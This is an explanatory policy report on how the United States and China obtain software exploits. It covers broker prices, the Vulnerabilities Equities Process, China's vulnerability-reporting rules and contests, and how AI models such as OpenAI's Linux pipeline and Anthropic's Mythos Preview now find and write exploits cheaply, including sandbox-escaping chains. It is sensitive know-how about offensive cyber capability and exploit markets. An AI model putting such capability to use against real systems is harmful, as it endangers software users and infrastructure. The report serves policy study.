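# How AI vulnerability discovery may change the way the United States and China acquire exploits

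## How governments obtain exploits, and what AI has changed

Intelligence services and militaries break into computers and phones mostly by exploiting mistakes in software. A service that knows about a useful mistake can read a target's messages for months or years, but it usually loses that access once the software's maker fixes the mistake. The United States and China both put great effort into acquiring such mistakes, and they have built quite different systems to do it. Both systems developed when finding one mistake took a skilled person months, but in 2026 AI models began finding them by the hundred.

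A *vulnerability*, or flaw, is a defect in software or hardware that an attacker could use. While the product's maker does not know about the flaw, no patch exists, and the flaw is called a *zero-day* because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker or the public knows, it becomes an *n-day*, which attackers can still use against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch. To take advantage of a flaw, someone has to write an *exploit*, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain access or control. A single exploit is rarely enough against a modern phone or browser, so attackers run several in sequence, which is called an *exploit chain*.

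A state can find flaws with its own staff and tools, buy them, or require other people to hand them over. The United States does the first and, increasingly, the second, according to DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. China also buys, and since 2021 its rules have obliged companies to report flaws to the state. (Theft works too. North Korea has gone after vulnerability researchers since 2022 to steal their tools.)

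### The life of an exploit

DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about thirty people between December 2024 and March 2025, including heads of exploit firms, American procurement officials and former intelligence officers. Many spoke only anonymously, and DeSombre Bernsen, who works in the field, warns that the findings are probably only part of the truth. The findings are a useful baseline because they describe the exploit trade just before the AI models of 2026.

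The work starts with a researcher reading the code of the target program, and of the other software it relies on, to look for small mistakes. This can take a while. The Linux kernel, for example, which is the core of the Linux operating system, had more than 27 million lines of code in 2024.

Many flaws are of no use to an attacker. When a researcher finds a useful one, they write an exploit and then test whether it works every time, whether it might alert the target, and whether it works on one version of the product or many. Testing takes longer when the customer is more cautious, which gives the product's maker more time to find and patch the flaw.

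The next step is to combine exploits into a chain. An attack through a web browser typically needs one exploit to run code inside the browser, another to escape the sandbox (the walled-off area where the browser confines web pages) and a third to take control of the whole machine. Not all exploits work together. A firm that is missing one may buy it from a *broker*, a middleman who buys exploits from researchers and resells them, often to governments.

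To sell a finished exploit to a government, a researcher needs either an existing government contract to sell through or an acquaintance in the right office. Most foreigners have neither, so they go to a broker, who may sell to another broker, each adding a mark-up. By the end, the buyer often does not know who found the flaw, and the finder does not know how many governments have it. *Bug collisions*, in which two or more parties independently discover the same vulnerability, add to the uncertainty, because a buyer who learns that someone else has the same exploit cannot tell whether they found the flaw independently or the seller sold it twice. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees thought collisions were becoming more common, because a handful of companies make most of the products worth attacking.

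Each time an agency uses an exploit, it risks exposing it. When a defender detects the exploit, the software's maker writes a patch. The exploit then gradually stops working as owners update their machines.

For a widely used product, DeSombre Bernsen puts the work at six to eighteen months of full-time research and engineering. This is a rough estimate based on interviews with three people who know the business: a former White House cyber official, a founding member of a research company, and a manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, who is also DeSombre Bernsen's husband (the study discloses this). Interviewees also guessed that thousands of people worldwide can find zero-days and write exploits for them, and that only a few hundred could learn to do it well. This scarcity presumably accounts for much of the high price of exploits.

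### What brokers offer

Some brokers publish what they will pay for exploits. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* collects public price lists as of early 2026, including one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates. SecurityWeek reported an older and much higher offer from Operation Zero, a Russian firm that named its end user only as "a non-NATO country". A "zero-click" exploit requires no action from the victim, while a "one-click" exploit requires the victim to open a link.

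| Target | Advertised offer | Broker |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click full chain | $5–7 million | Crowdfense |
| Android, zero-click full chain | $5 million | Crowdfense |
| Chrome browser, one-click full chain | $2–3 million | Crowdfense |
| iPhone or Android chain | up to $20 million (2023) | Operation Zero |

These are advertised prices, and brokers have good reason to advertise high ones. Crowdfense gave its programme a total budget of $30 million in 2024, enough for four to six of the iPhone chains at the top of its list. Actual sale prices are mostly secret. Still, brokers offer far more than the legal alternative, the "bug bounties" that software makers pay researchers for reporting flaws to them. ForkLog gives Google's record bounty as $605,000, paid in 2022 for a chain of five Android flaws, and Crowdfense offers about eight times that.

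Prices also vary widely by target. TrendAI notes that flaws in edge devices, the firewalls and remote-access boxes between an organisation's network and the internet, sell for far less than exploit chains for phones. These flaws are almost as useful to a spy who wants to get into a company.

### Which steps AI has made cheaper

The clearest cost figures come from a single experiment. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a pipeline of AI agents on the Linux kernel. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports that in one run the agents validated 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities and drafted patches for them, at an API cost of $1.2 million (the API is the metered service through which customers use a model). These vulnerabilities let someone with an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator, or "root".

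The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes the pipeline's stages, which closely match the early life of an exploit. Agents identified the parts of the kernel that a low-privileged user can reach and searched them for flaws, producing 2,308 candidates. Other agents tried to trigger each candidate in an isolated test machine, and succeeded with 1,724 within 30 hours. Agents then tested which of these an attacker could use, and wrote exploits to prove it. They also drafted patches, and human researchers reviewed the results before sending them to the kernel's maintainers. After merging duplicates and variants, OpenAI had 948 distinct flaws that gave root access.

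That comes to $1,279 per success, including the cost of failed attempts and of patches, which a spy agency would not need. The figure excludes the reviewers' salaries and the cost of building the pipeline and training the model.

The cost is also falling quickly. In July 2026, an earlier OpenAI model found and exploited 166 such flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The cost per flaw fell by more than half over the next three months, even though developers kept fixing the kernel during that time.

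The $1,279 and Crowdfense's $5 million are prices for different goods, so comparing them doesn't show that the market is finished. A local privilege escalation is the last exploit in a chain, useless to an attacker who has no way into the machine. Linux's source code is public, but much of the software governments want to break into is closed, so a model, like a person, has to work from the compiled program. The agents attacked a standard Linux distribution on virtual machines, with its usual protections switched on. That is a fair test of whether an exploit works, but it gives little evidence of whether the exploit would go unnoticed on a foreign ministry's server.

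Many of these flaws would also have been poor zero-days to stockpile. Radar Digital reports that ten days after the run began, the kernel already had fixes for 61 of them, developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. Some of this activity followed OpenAI's own reports, and some came from Linux developers who had found the same flaws independently. These bug collisions suggest that if a model can find a flaw for a thousand dollars, somebody else will soon find it too.

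Other results suggest that AI may also be able to gain initial access to a system and chain vulnerabilities together. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI's model, since named GPT-6 Cyber, also found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model wrote a browser exploit that chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. Working on its own, the same model wrote an exploit that gave full control of a FreeBSD file server over the network without an account.

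AI has made it cheap to find flaws in code it can read, sort the usable ones from the rest, and write a first working exploit. Chaining exploits seems to be getting cheaper too. It is less clear whether the same is true of testing exploits to the standard of a cautious intelligence agency, although some of the ten or more new techniques in the Linux run do make exploits more reliable. Selling exploits has hardly changed, because its problems come from secrecy and mistrust. It is disputed whether governments will still need to buy many exploits.

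### More flaws, somewhat more attacks

The effect of easier discovery is visible in attacks, though it is smaller than the OpenAI figures might suggest.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examined flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Monthly entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, known as CVEs, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the year's disclosures, or one in 431, according to *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026). But the number of exploited flaws still rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

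Most of that increase came from n-days. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, puts the monthly average of exploited flaws at 10.5 for 2025 and 18 for the first eight months of 2026. Zero-days accounted for eight of the earlier figure and 11 of the later one. By subtraction, n-days went from roughly two and a half a month to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and public announcements and turn them into exploits quickly. They offer this as a possibility; the counts alone cannot confirm it. August was an outlier, with 22 zero-days, and without it the monthly average for 2026 would be between nine and ten. (Google's zero-days are not quite the ones defined above. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw if attackers used it before a patch was public, whether or not the maker knew.)

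In the study, half of the flaws that AI had probably found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes this largely to researchers pointing their agents at sensitive infrastructure. It also warns that public data undercounts AI discoveries, because catalogue entries have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws without requesting an entry.

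*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report on the first half of the year from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, combined a tally of flaws Anthropic was credited with finding with a Berkeley list of AI-assisted discoveries. It then checked them against VulnCheck's own list of exploited flaws. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities. Garrity concluded that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

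Both findings can be true because they address different questions. Garrity asked whether flaws found by AI are more likely to be attacked. Google's main result is a rise in the total number of attacks. If AI contributed to that rise, it did so by helping attackers exploit flaws that had already been published, and who found a flaw makes no difference to those attackers. In Google's example, an AI agent called Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

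AI-found flaws are more serious on average than other flaws, but they are no more likely to be of the kind attackers favour. More than half of the flaws attackers used in 2026 had a high-risk rating from Google. Google rated 58% of AI-found flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws, which leaves about 3% of each group with a higher rating.

Garrity's comparison, however, rests on only fourteen cases, and six more would have raised the rate to 1.9%. The 1.4% benchmark is also slightly odd, since it is the number of flaws added to VulnCheck's exploited list in the half-year, including old ones, divided by the number published in that period. New flaws have had less time to attract attackers, so a fairer benchmark would probably be lower, and AI-found flaws would look worse against it. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points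 out that the large discovery programmes at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI began only in April and May. Among flaws that are attacked, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so much of what those programmes found in the spring could not have shown up as exploited by June.

Both datasets have a larger gap for anyone studying governments. They include a flaw only when someone publishes it or catches an attacker using it. If an intelligence service finds a zero-day with its own AI, tells nobody and uses it sparingly, the flaw won't appear in either dataset.

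## How the United States buys exploits and decides which flaws to disclose

The American government has highly skilled hackers, many of them at the National Security Agency (NSA), but it increasingly buys exploits from private firms. When it obtains a zero-day, officials from several agencies are supposed to weigh whether to keep it for spying or tell the product's maker. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests an agency has at stake. So far, AI has put more strain on the VEP than on exploit purchases.

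### Contractors, subcontractors and middlemen

Most of what the public knows about how the United States buys exploits comes from DeSombre Bernsen's interview study. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, called the American part of that study excellent because the interviewees work in the American market. But many of the contracts are secret, so outsiders can't check what they said about prices.

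The buyers include the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the FBI. Some agencies can take a single exploit and build the rest of the operation around it, while others lack the staff for that and need a finished product.

Large defence contractors such as RTX (formerly Raytheon), L3Harris and Peraton compete for the main contracts. They often can't do all the work themselves, so they subcontract parts of it to small research firms or even individuals, who tend to prefer flexible hours and a workplace that feels less like a defence company.

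Under some contracts, the contractor supplies researchers to work alongside the government's own team. Under others, it sells exploits one at a time or by subscription, where the agency pays a flat fee for everything the firm finds in a year. Agencies with the least expertise can buy "access as a service", in which the contractor provides a complete spying tool and keeps it working for an agreed period. A 2023 executive order bars agencies from using commercial spyware that poses significant security risks to the United States or that foreign governments are likely to misuse.

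Small firms find most of the exploits but can rarely sell them directly to the government. To get its own contract, a company needs audited accounts and often security clearances for its staff and premises. Foreigners generally can't hold a clearance, and some customers informally restrict which nationalities can work on their contracts. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that foreigners' work still reaches the government through brokers.

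A former official in the White House cyber office said a researcher who doesn't know the going rate might sell a good bug for $100,000, and mark-ups could raise the price to between $750,000 and $1 million by the time it reached the customer. This is one interviewee's illustration, and some of the difference may pay for testing and engineering. But if the figures are roughly right, the researcher gets between 10% and 13% of what the government pays. Even if AI made the discovery free, an agency buying through the same middlemen would save at most $100,000.

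The government's caution also raises the price of exploits. Agencies want exploits that almost never fail and that the target is very unlikely to notice, and the long testing this requires is a risk for the seller. A large contractor can survive a lost sale, but one faulty exploit may bankrupt a small one. DeSombre Bernsen proposes that the government sponsor its own broker, inside one of the non-profit research centres it already funds, so that small firms can sell without going through a large contractor. DeSombre Bernsen also proposes that Cyber Command fund research on n-days, which are cheaper and often good enough.

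### How a flaw goes through the VEP

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software that many websites use. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, denied this and revealed the VEP as evidence that the government favors disclosing flaws.

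It had not been much of a process until then. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told the newsletter Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA was reviewing its flaws, and that it did so internally. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* also gives an account of the procedure. The government revised its charter in 2017, and the main steps are these:

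1. An agency that learns of a new zero-day sends a description to the VEP's secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies.
3. Those agencies have five business days to say whether the decision would affect their own work, offensive or defensive.
4. If they disagree, their experts try to settle it. Failing that, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month and votes if it can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
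5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw has seven business days to tell the maker. If the decision is to keep it, the board looks at it again a year later.

The procedure covers flaws that government staff find or receive from contractors or friendly governments. If officials learn that criminals or foreign states are exploiting a flaw the board has kept secret, the board has one business day to reconsider.

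The board has members from ten departments and agencies and none from outside government. They include the CIA, the Justice Department and the Defense Department (since renamed the Department of War), which includes the NSA and Cyber Command. Homeland Security, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and State also have seats, and they have more reason to worry about American companies and infrastructure.

Under the 2017 charter, the board is supposed to disclose a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw and how much harm could follow. They also ask whether the maker can fix it and whether users will install the fix. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers or police, and whether another method would do the same job. They also consider how relations with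 industry and allies could change if people learned that the government knew about the flaw.

The board has no formula for weighing these factors. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs the firm Luta Security, told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble judging the risk from flaws in its own products, because it doesn't know how many other companies have built the code into medical devices or bank machines. The board can also stop short of full disclosure and warn selected organisations or restrict how agencies use the flaw.

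The exemptions are probably the VEP's biggest weakness. An agency does not have to submit a flaw that it bought under a non-disclosure agreement, or one that a foreign agency shared under a memorandum of understanding. It only has to report the flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has excluded. DeSombre Bernsen therefore seems to overstate the VEP's reach in writing that every flaw sold to the government goes through it unless an agency gets a waiver for an urgent national security need.

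A seller that wants to sell the same flaw to someone else has an obvious reason to ask for a non-disclosure agreement, which can exempt the flaw from review. The flaws that escape review may therefore be the ones that the most buyers have. An agency that buys a finished spying tool also has nothing to submit if the contractor doesn't reveal how the tool works. The FBI gave this reason in 2016 when it didn't submit to the VEP the method it had bought to unlock the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone.

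### Thirty-nine disclosures

The government has published one set of figures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had decided in an earlier year to keep secret. The office could not say how many of them makers later patched, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that number.

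Senator Ron Wyden's office released the one-page document as the Biden administration was ending. The law requires public figures going back to 2018, but Zero Day found that ODNI had released only those for 2023.

The public figures omit the most important number, which is how many flaws the board kept. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that was true in 2023, the board kept no more than four that year. Even if every kept flaw stayed useful for seven years, keeping four a year would give a stock of fewer than thirty, which seems low for a government with several hacking agencies. The 90% figure may no longer hold, or the agencies may get much of what they use through the exemptions, but there isn't enough public data to tell whether either explanation is right.

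ODNI also didn't explain why the board changed its mind about the ten older flaws, or how long agencies had been using them. If the board changed its mind because someone else had started exploiting them, that would be valuable evidence about how often other people find flaws the government already knows about. An aide to Wyden also complained that the public can't tell how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. Congress's intelligence committees receive a classified report with more of the totals, but Wyden's office says that isn't enough for proper oversight either.

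### A thousand flaws at once

The board's workload in 2023 appears to have been manageable, but AI tools can now produce a larger one in a weekend. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that an AI system from the security firm Mandiant found more than 100 critical vulnerabilities in two days during a single investigation, over twice as many as the American government disclosed in a year.

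Suppose the NSA ran something like OpenAI's Linux experiment and found the same 948 flaws. It would send them all to the secretariat, which would have one business day to notify the agencies. Each agency would then have five business days to respond, so it would have to review about 190 flaws a day. One official working eight hours a day would have about two and a half minutes per flaw to judge who uses the affected code and what an attacker could do with it.

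If the agencies disagree about one flaw in ten, 95 cases go to the board. At ten minutes per case, its monthly meeting would last two full working days. If the board then disclosed 90% of all the flaws, the NSA would have to report 853 of them within seven business days, or about 122 a day. The 95 withheld flaws would come back for review a year later, along with any flaws found in the next run.

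Even when nobody objects, these deadlines allow up to 13 business days between submitting a flaw and telling the maker about it. In OpenAI's case, developers had fixed, begun patching or publicly discussed 403 of the 948 flaws within ten days of the run's start. A secret government run would have prompted fewer fixes and less discussion, but some of the flaws would still have become public while officials were deciding whether to keep them secret.

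This example deliberately assumes a heavy workload. The NSA has little use for 948 ways to gain administrator access to a Linux machine, and might ask to keep five. Officials could also reduce the work by grouping similar flaws, or by using a model to write the descriptions and check who uses the code. A more realistic worry is that reviewers with two minutes per flaw will accept whatever the submitting agency recommends. An agency could then keep a dangerous flaw fairly easily by submitting enough others in the same week.

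Disclosing everything would not solve the problem either, because somebody has to write and install the patches. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to validating and fixing them. Companies using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in its Glasswing project had found more than ten thousand flaws by May 2026. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, warns that so many discoveries could exceed what developers can test and fix. This makes it a bigger problem that the intelligence agencies don't track whether anyone patches the flaws they disclose. Reporting a flaw protects nobody until it is patched, and in the meantime more people know about it.

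### How long a secret lasts

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on whether others will find it. The government could use a flaw that nobody else would ever find at little risk to Americans. But if a Chinese or Russian team is likely to find the flaw next month, keeping it secret gives the government only a few weeks of access before that team can use it against American computers.

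Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different parties independently find the same flaw, and got rather different results. RAND, a research organisation, studied a private collection of about 200 zero-days, which lasted about seven years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed around 5.7% of them. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws in products such as browsers and Android, and estimated that two or more parties independently discover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

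The figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. RAND compared one group's secret collection of flaws with those that later became public. Herr, Schneier and Morris used reports to software makers, which come from many people who search the same popular products and have a reason to report what they find. Neither method could detect a foreign spy agency that found a flaw and kept it secret, so both figures are probably too low for the board's purposes.

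At 5.7% a year, about 75% of a stockpile would still be secret after five years. At 20%, a third would be. If AI pushed the rate to 50%, 3% would still be secret.

Nobody knows whether 50% is realistic, but OpenAI's Linux run suggests that rates are rising for at least some software. If just one in ten of those 403 flaws had been found independently, that would be about 4% of the total in ten days, not far below the rate RAND found for a whole year. The Linux kernel is an extreme case because its code is public and several AI companies are searching it. A flaw in an obscure Chinese router might go much longer before anyone else finds it.

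When flaws cost less to find, they are also easier to replace. An agency that can quickly find another flaw gives up less by disclosing the one it has. This applies mainly to software that models can search easily, and a full exploit chain for a new iPhone is still hard to replace.

Reviewing kept flaws once a year made sense when they stayed secret for seven years. At RAND's rate, outsiders would expose about one in eighteen before the board's next review, but at 50% a year they would expose half. Private researchers already work to shorter deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, gives makers a limited time to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. According to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026), that window will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Project Zero could then find, report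 and publish a flaw within a couple of months of the board's decision to keep it.

### Replacing the process, or repairing it

Two people who know the VEP well now want to move beyond it: Michael Daniel, the former Obama adviser, and Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar and former strategist at CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that AI will discover so many flaws that the United States must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. They point out that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the makers, so the wish to disclose did not come only from the defensive agencies.

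*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026), an earlier essay, gives another reason to think the balance has shifted. Healey recalls January 2003, when the SQL Slammer worm spread so widely that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week to patch the flaw. He expects AI to bring back such incidents in the near term, with more of the damage coming from widespread flaws and less from stealthy intrusions. If Healey is right, the board should worry more about flaws in common software, even when they are useful to spies.

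Others want to keep the VEP but update it. Rapid7, a security company, calls for changes to the process and more money for public vulnerability catalogues. It also wants AI companies to make standard disclosures about what their models can do. A paper summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues for national and international coordination of disclosure among governments, software makers, infrastructure operators and emergency response teams.

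The government has meanwhile set up a separate channel, Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI finds. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) traces it to a June 2026 executive order in which President Trump called for a clearinghouse to speed up the discovery of flaws and the distribution of fixes. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it and work with AI developers and infrastructure operators, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts quoted in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

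Gold Eagle could reduce the VEP's workload if agencies sent most of their AI-found flaws straight to it and asked the board to review only the few they wanted to keep. But the Department of War includes the NSA and Cyber Command, so a company that reports a flaw to get it fixed may wonder whether they will also read the report. Clear rules against using those reports for offense would help address that concern.

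Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the 2017 charter, made the classic argument for weighing each flaw. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes his view that the government may need some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Even with AI finding flaws, the argument is still a good one for a rare exploit against a well-defended foreign target, and the board has time to consider a few of those properly, but it is much weaker for the hundredth flaw in the Linux kernel.

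The VEP's early years are another reason not to scrap it without a replacement, because the NSA then more or less decided for itself which flaws to disclose. A new policy would not necessarily favour disclosure. The law covers only the reporting requirements, so a president can change the rest and need only report the change to the intelligence committees. Healey told Zero Day in early 2025 that the Trump administration might decide the government was disclosing too much and make keeping flaws secret the default.

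## How China collects flaws through law, contests and contractors

Since 2021, China has required software companies to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) within two days of finding them, whereas companies in the United States can usually fix their own flaws without telling the government. The Chinese state was already collecting flaws from hacking contests and security companies before the rule, and it also hires contractors to find and use them. AI could increase the supply from all of these sources. The reporting rule could become especially valuable to the state, because companies have to report a flaw even if a patch is months away.

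### Where a report goes

The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities (RMSV) took effect in September 2021. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, another Atlantic Council study, used the rules, membership lists and Chinese government websites to work out where the reports go:

1. A company learns of a flaw in its product, from its own staff or from an outside researcher, and files a report with MIIT within 48 hours. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the process encourages companies to include code that demonstrates the flaw.
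2. MIIT shares the report with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre for responding to computer emergencies.
3. CNCERT/CC passes data to partner organisations, which are supposed to use it to protect their customers. One partner is the Beijing office of the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Another is Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.

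So a spy agency can get reports that companies filed with an industry regulator. It isn't publicly known how soon MIIT passes them on or how much detail the partners see.

Under the same rules, independent researchers generally can't publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and they can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker. A Chinese researcher can report an iPhone flaw to Apple, for example, but can't legally sell it to a broker in Dubai.

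Sources disagree about who has to report. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, lists the duty to report within two days only for companies that provide a product, and only for flaws in that product. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, applies the duty to network operators as well. Cary and Del Rosso include flaws in products that a company merely uses, and DeSombre Bernsen's reading is broader still. The narrow reading seems most likely to be correct, because the rules separately "encourage" other organisations and individuals to report flaws to MIIT, which would be pointless if they were already required to.

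In practice, companies may find it hard to ignore encouragement from a Chinese ministry. On 24 November 2021, an Alibaba Cloud engineer told the Apache Software Foundation about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many programs. According to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, MIIT learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December, the day the flaw became public. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months.

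Log4j was Apache's product, so on the narrow reading Alibaba had no duty to report the flaw. *Apache Log4j bug*, an article in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, also describes the law as encouraging companies to tell the government first. The punishment fits this reading, since MIIT withdrew a privilege instead of imposing a fine. Withdrawing the privilege may also have been the more effective threat, because losing the ministry's approval could drive customers away, while the fine for a product maker that refuses to comply is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), a tiny sum for Alibaba.

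The law also covers foreign companies that do business in China, and at least some comply. DeSombre Bernsen names as one example Schneider Electric, whose industrial control equipment is also used in American infrastructure.

### The intelligence service's own suppliers

The MSS also gets flaws directly. Its 13th Bureau runs a vulnerability database, the CNNVD, and private security companies can apply to become the database's "technical support units". There were 15 of these units in 2016 and 151 in 2023.

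Members must keep supplying flaws. According to Cary and Del Rosso, a company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. It must also give early warning of at least ten critical flaws that it sees attackers using. The lower tiers have smaller quotas. Cary and Del Rosso add up the minimums for all 151 companies and get 1,190 researchers and 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical.

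These totals are what the members have promised, and nobody outside the system knows what they deliver. The database doesn't credit entries to member companies, and each published entry matches something already public elsewhere. Any flaws the MSS keeps to itself would not be in the database.

Some evidence suggests that the MSS has withheld flaws. In 2017, Priscilla Moriuchi and Bill Ladd of the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the CNNVD was slow to publish some of the most serious flaws. They concluded that the MSS was probably first assessing whether its own hackers could use them. Cary and Del Rosso note that the database's monthly reports now go back only to November 2017, the month that study came out, because the MSS deleted the older data from its website.

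Companies join partly for the benefits, which Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* lists as cash, certificates, honorary titles and better access to government contracts. AI is well suited to filling quotas like these. At the $1,279 per flaw that OpenAI paid in its Linux experiment, a top-tier company could fill its annual quota of 35 for about $45,000. The five critical flaws required would be harder to find, because flaws that need an existing account on the machine, like those in the Linux experiment, rarely get a critical rating. The MSS may have to raise its quotas or base them on something other than the number of flaws.

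### Contests that stay in China

Chinese teams used to do very well at foreign hacking contests such as Pwn2Own, where researchers win money by breaking into phones and browsers and the makers then get to fix the flaws. In 2017 Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company Qihoo 360, said that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. Cary and Del Rosso date the police ministry's ban on travelling to these contests to 2017, while DeSombre Bernsen cites a 2018 notice that also required contests inside China to report their flaws to the ministry. Informal pressure may have come before the written rule. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own fell to zero, and one firm, Beijing Chaitin, told a newspaper that it would prioritize sending flaws to the CNNVD instead.

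The Tianfu Cup began in 2018 as a Chinese replacement for Pwn2Own. It produced the best-documented case of a contest exploit reaching state hackers. Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that the Chinese government had used a prize-winning iPhone exploit from the contest to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Drawing on earlier research on Chinese contractors, DeSombre Bernsen writes that the police ministry passed demonstration code to private firms to finish when a contest entry was not yet a full exploit chain.

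Contests also help the state find skilled hackers. In a 2024 study for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Eugenio Benincasa found that China's ten largest national competitions of one common type attract more than 11,000 participants on average. Some of these contests have links to the military or the MSS, and companies recruit from them.

The contests have since become more secretive. Recorded Future reports that in 2024 the organisers of the Tianfu Cup did not hold it publicly, and the organisers of another contest, the Matrix Cup, disclosed almost nothing about the exploits competitors used. The Matrix Cup had a prize pool of $2.75 million, nearly twice that of Pwn2Own.

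China has not completely cut its researchers off from foreign technology companies. Benincasa, of the Swiss university ETH Zurich, found that Chinese researchers supplied 27% of the flaws reported to the bug bounty programmes of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android between 2017 and 2023. Researchers whom DeSombre Bernsen interviewed suspect that the security services tolerate such reporting because some of the best hackers care more about international recognition than money.

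### Cheap contractors and shared exploits

Chinese agencies also buy exploits, usually for less than Western ones pay. Selling a flaw illegally can bring a fine and up to 15 days' detention, and the ban on sending details abroad removes most other customers. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the government uses its position as the dominant buyer to hold prices down. Chinese contract prices are as hard to find as American ones, but contest prizes give some idea of them. The whole Matrix Cup prize pool was about half the lowest price Crowdfense advertises for one iPhone exploit chain.

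Chinese contractors often do a wider range of work than their American counterparts. iSoon, a company in Chengdu whose internal files leaked, sold hacking tools and stolen data, and hacked for hire. Its website listed more than fifty clients, many of them provincial and city police departments. Larger companies such as Qi An Xin, Huawei and Qihoo 360 work directly for the military and pass some jobs to smaller firms. China also buys exploits from foreigners. The United States blacklisted COSEINC, a Singaporean exploit firm, in 2021, probably for selling to the Chinese government.

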